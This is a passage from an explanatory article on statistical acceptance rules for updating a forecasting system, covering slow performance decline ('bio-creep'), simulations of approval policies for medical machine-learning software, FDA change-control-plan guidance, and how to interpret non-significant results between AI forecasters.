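Before the test begins, the operator chooses the largest acceptable loss, the maximum number of questions and the confidence level. The following rule uses a margin of 0.005 and confidence sequences for all comparisons:

| Result on the same new questions | Decision |
|---|---|
| The update is clearly better than the live version, and a loss of more than 0.005 against the original and the best earlier version is ruled out | Accept the update |
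| The result is unclear and the maximum has not been reached | Hold: keep the live version and let the update forecast without being used |
| The maximum has been reached and the result is still unclear | Drop the update |
| An update already in use is clearly worse than the version it replaced, or than the original | Reverse: restore the best earlier version |

The last row requires the replaced version to keep forecasting after the switch. An operator might reasonably reverse an update on weaker evidence than was needed to accept it, because returning to a saved version is easy.

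The rule favours the existing version, but favouring it isn't always the right choice. If switching takes no effort, if the forecasts can't hurt anyone, and if updates are as likely to improve the forecaster as to make it worse, the operator gets the best expected score by using whichever version is ahead, even if the lead could easily be luck. A strict test makes more sense when mistakes do serious damage, when updates often make the forecaster worse, or when the operator wants to claim publicly that the forecaster is improving.

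### How small losses add up

A weaker rule would accept any update that isn't clearly worse than the last version. Suppose every update makes the Brier score 0.002 worse, and the operator tests each one on 330 independent questions. The standard error is about 0.0036, so the test detects the loss only about 8% of the time. After 20 accepted updates, a forecaster that started at 0.18 is at 0.22. Comparing it with the original version would have made this loss obvious, because 0.04 is about 11 standard errors.

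Drug regulators call this decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, using medical software that sorts patients into sick and healthy. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients identified) or specificity (the share of healthy patients identified) and worsened neither by more than 5 percentage points. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which one improved, so both declined over time.

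When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. Comparing each update with every earlier approved version kept them at about 78%.

Comparing updates only with the original worked almost as well in that simulation but failed in another, where the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better. The software started at about 70% on both measures and finished at 75% under this rule, compared with 80% under the stricter rule. Once the software had improved, the original was too easy to beat, so later updates were accepted even though they lost much of the gain. A forecaster's original version also becomes easier to beat as its knowledge goes out of date. The acceptance rule above therefore also compares updates with the best earlier version, though if an operator picks that version from many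 candidates using one set of questions, the choice will partly reflect luck.

Strict rules can also delay good updates. Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that retrained the same model on more and more data. Sensitivity averaged 92% over the whole period when every update was accepted, compared with 83% under the strict rule, though it ended at about 95% in both cases. If most updates are good, an operator loses more by waiting than by occasionally accepting a bad one.

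The strict rule failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing. In that simulation, each proposed update was worse on average but better at certain times, and the rule sometimes approved one while it was temporarily better. Both measures finished at about 63%, compared with 77% for the original version without updates. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the rankings are fairly stable before using their rules. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also warns that standard methods for controlling errors over a long series of tests work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

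Choe and Ramdas' intervals remain valid when conditions change, but they describe the average difference so far, which may not last. Feng and colleagues also concede that their strict rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic rule handle the updates in between.

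### What US law requires of medical software

Since December 2022, U.S. law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to a medical device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI.

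FDA recommends comparing each modified version with both the original device and the last modified version. Both comparisons are needed to catch a slow decline. The manufacturer should set the acceptance criteria in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. If an update fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install the update. FDA allows another test if the failure is unrelated to the plan. An operator who copies this exception for a forecaster should define it narrowly, because retesting until an update passes is another way of repeatedly checking the results.

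These are recommendations, and FDA says manufacturers can use other methods that meet the legal requirements. FDA replaced this text in August 2025 with a new edition, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also describes as nonbinding. But once FDA has authorised a plan, a manufacturer that departs from it will probably need a new application for any significant change. The 2025 edition includes a flowchart for such decisions, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

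The law provides one protection against slow decline. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes, so a series of small losses can't lower the standard for the next device without a review. However, FDA notes that a changed version can become the standard after FDA clears it in a later application.

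FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs its own updates, and it suggests that manufacturers limit what those updates can change. However, Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that, according to an FDA official, the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a change control plan of any kind.

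### When the test finds no difference

A non-significant result can mean either that the update made no difference or that the test was too small to detect one, and the confidence interval helps distinguish the two. With 100 independent questions, the interval is about ±0.013, and the test would miss a true gain of 0.01 about two times in three. FutureSearch considers a lasting difference of that size substantial, so a non-significant result from 100 questions is very weak evidence that the update made no important difference.

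With about 1,900 questions, a null result is more informative. FutureSearch found a difference of 0.0005 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with a p-value of 0.85. If the interval was again about ±0.003, the result rules out a difference of more than about 0.0035 in either direction. The two models may still differ slightly, but detecting a true difference of 0.0005 would take about 130,000 questions.

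To show that an update did no harm, an operator has to choose a margin and rule out any larger loss. If the update makes no difference, ruling out a loss of more than 0.005 with 80% power takes about 1,300 independent questions, and ruling out a loss of more than 0.002 takes about 8,300. Detecting gains of those sizes takes just as many questions.

An average effect of zero can also come from effects that cancel out. At maximum effort, FutureSearch's two agent programs were tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days the one from the model's maker had a Brier score of 0.154, while the other scored about 0.144. An update might similarly improve forecasts of next week's inflation figure and worsen forecasts of next year's elections. Checking each topic and horizon separately can reveal this, but each check uses fewer questions, so its interval is wider, and running more checks makes it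 more likely that one will look significant by chance.
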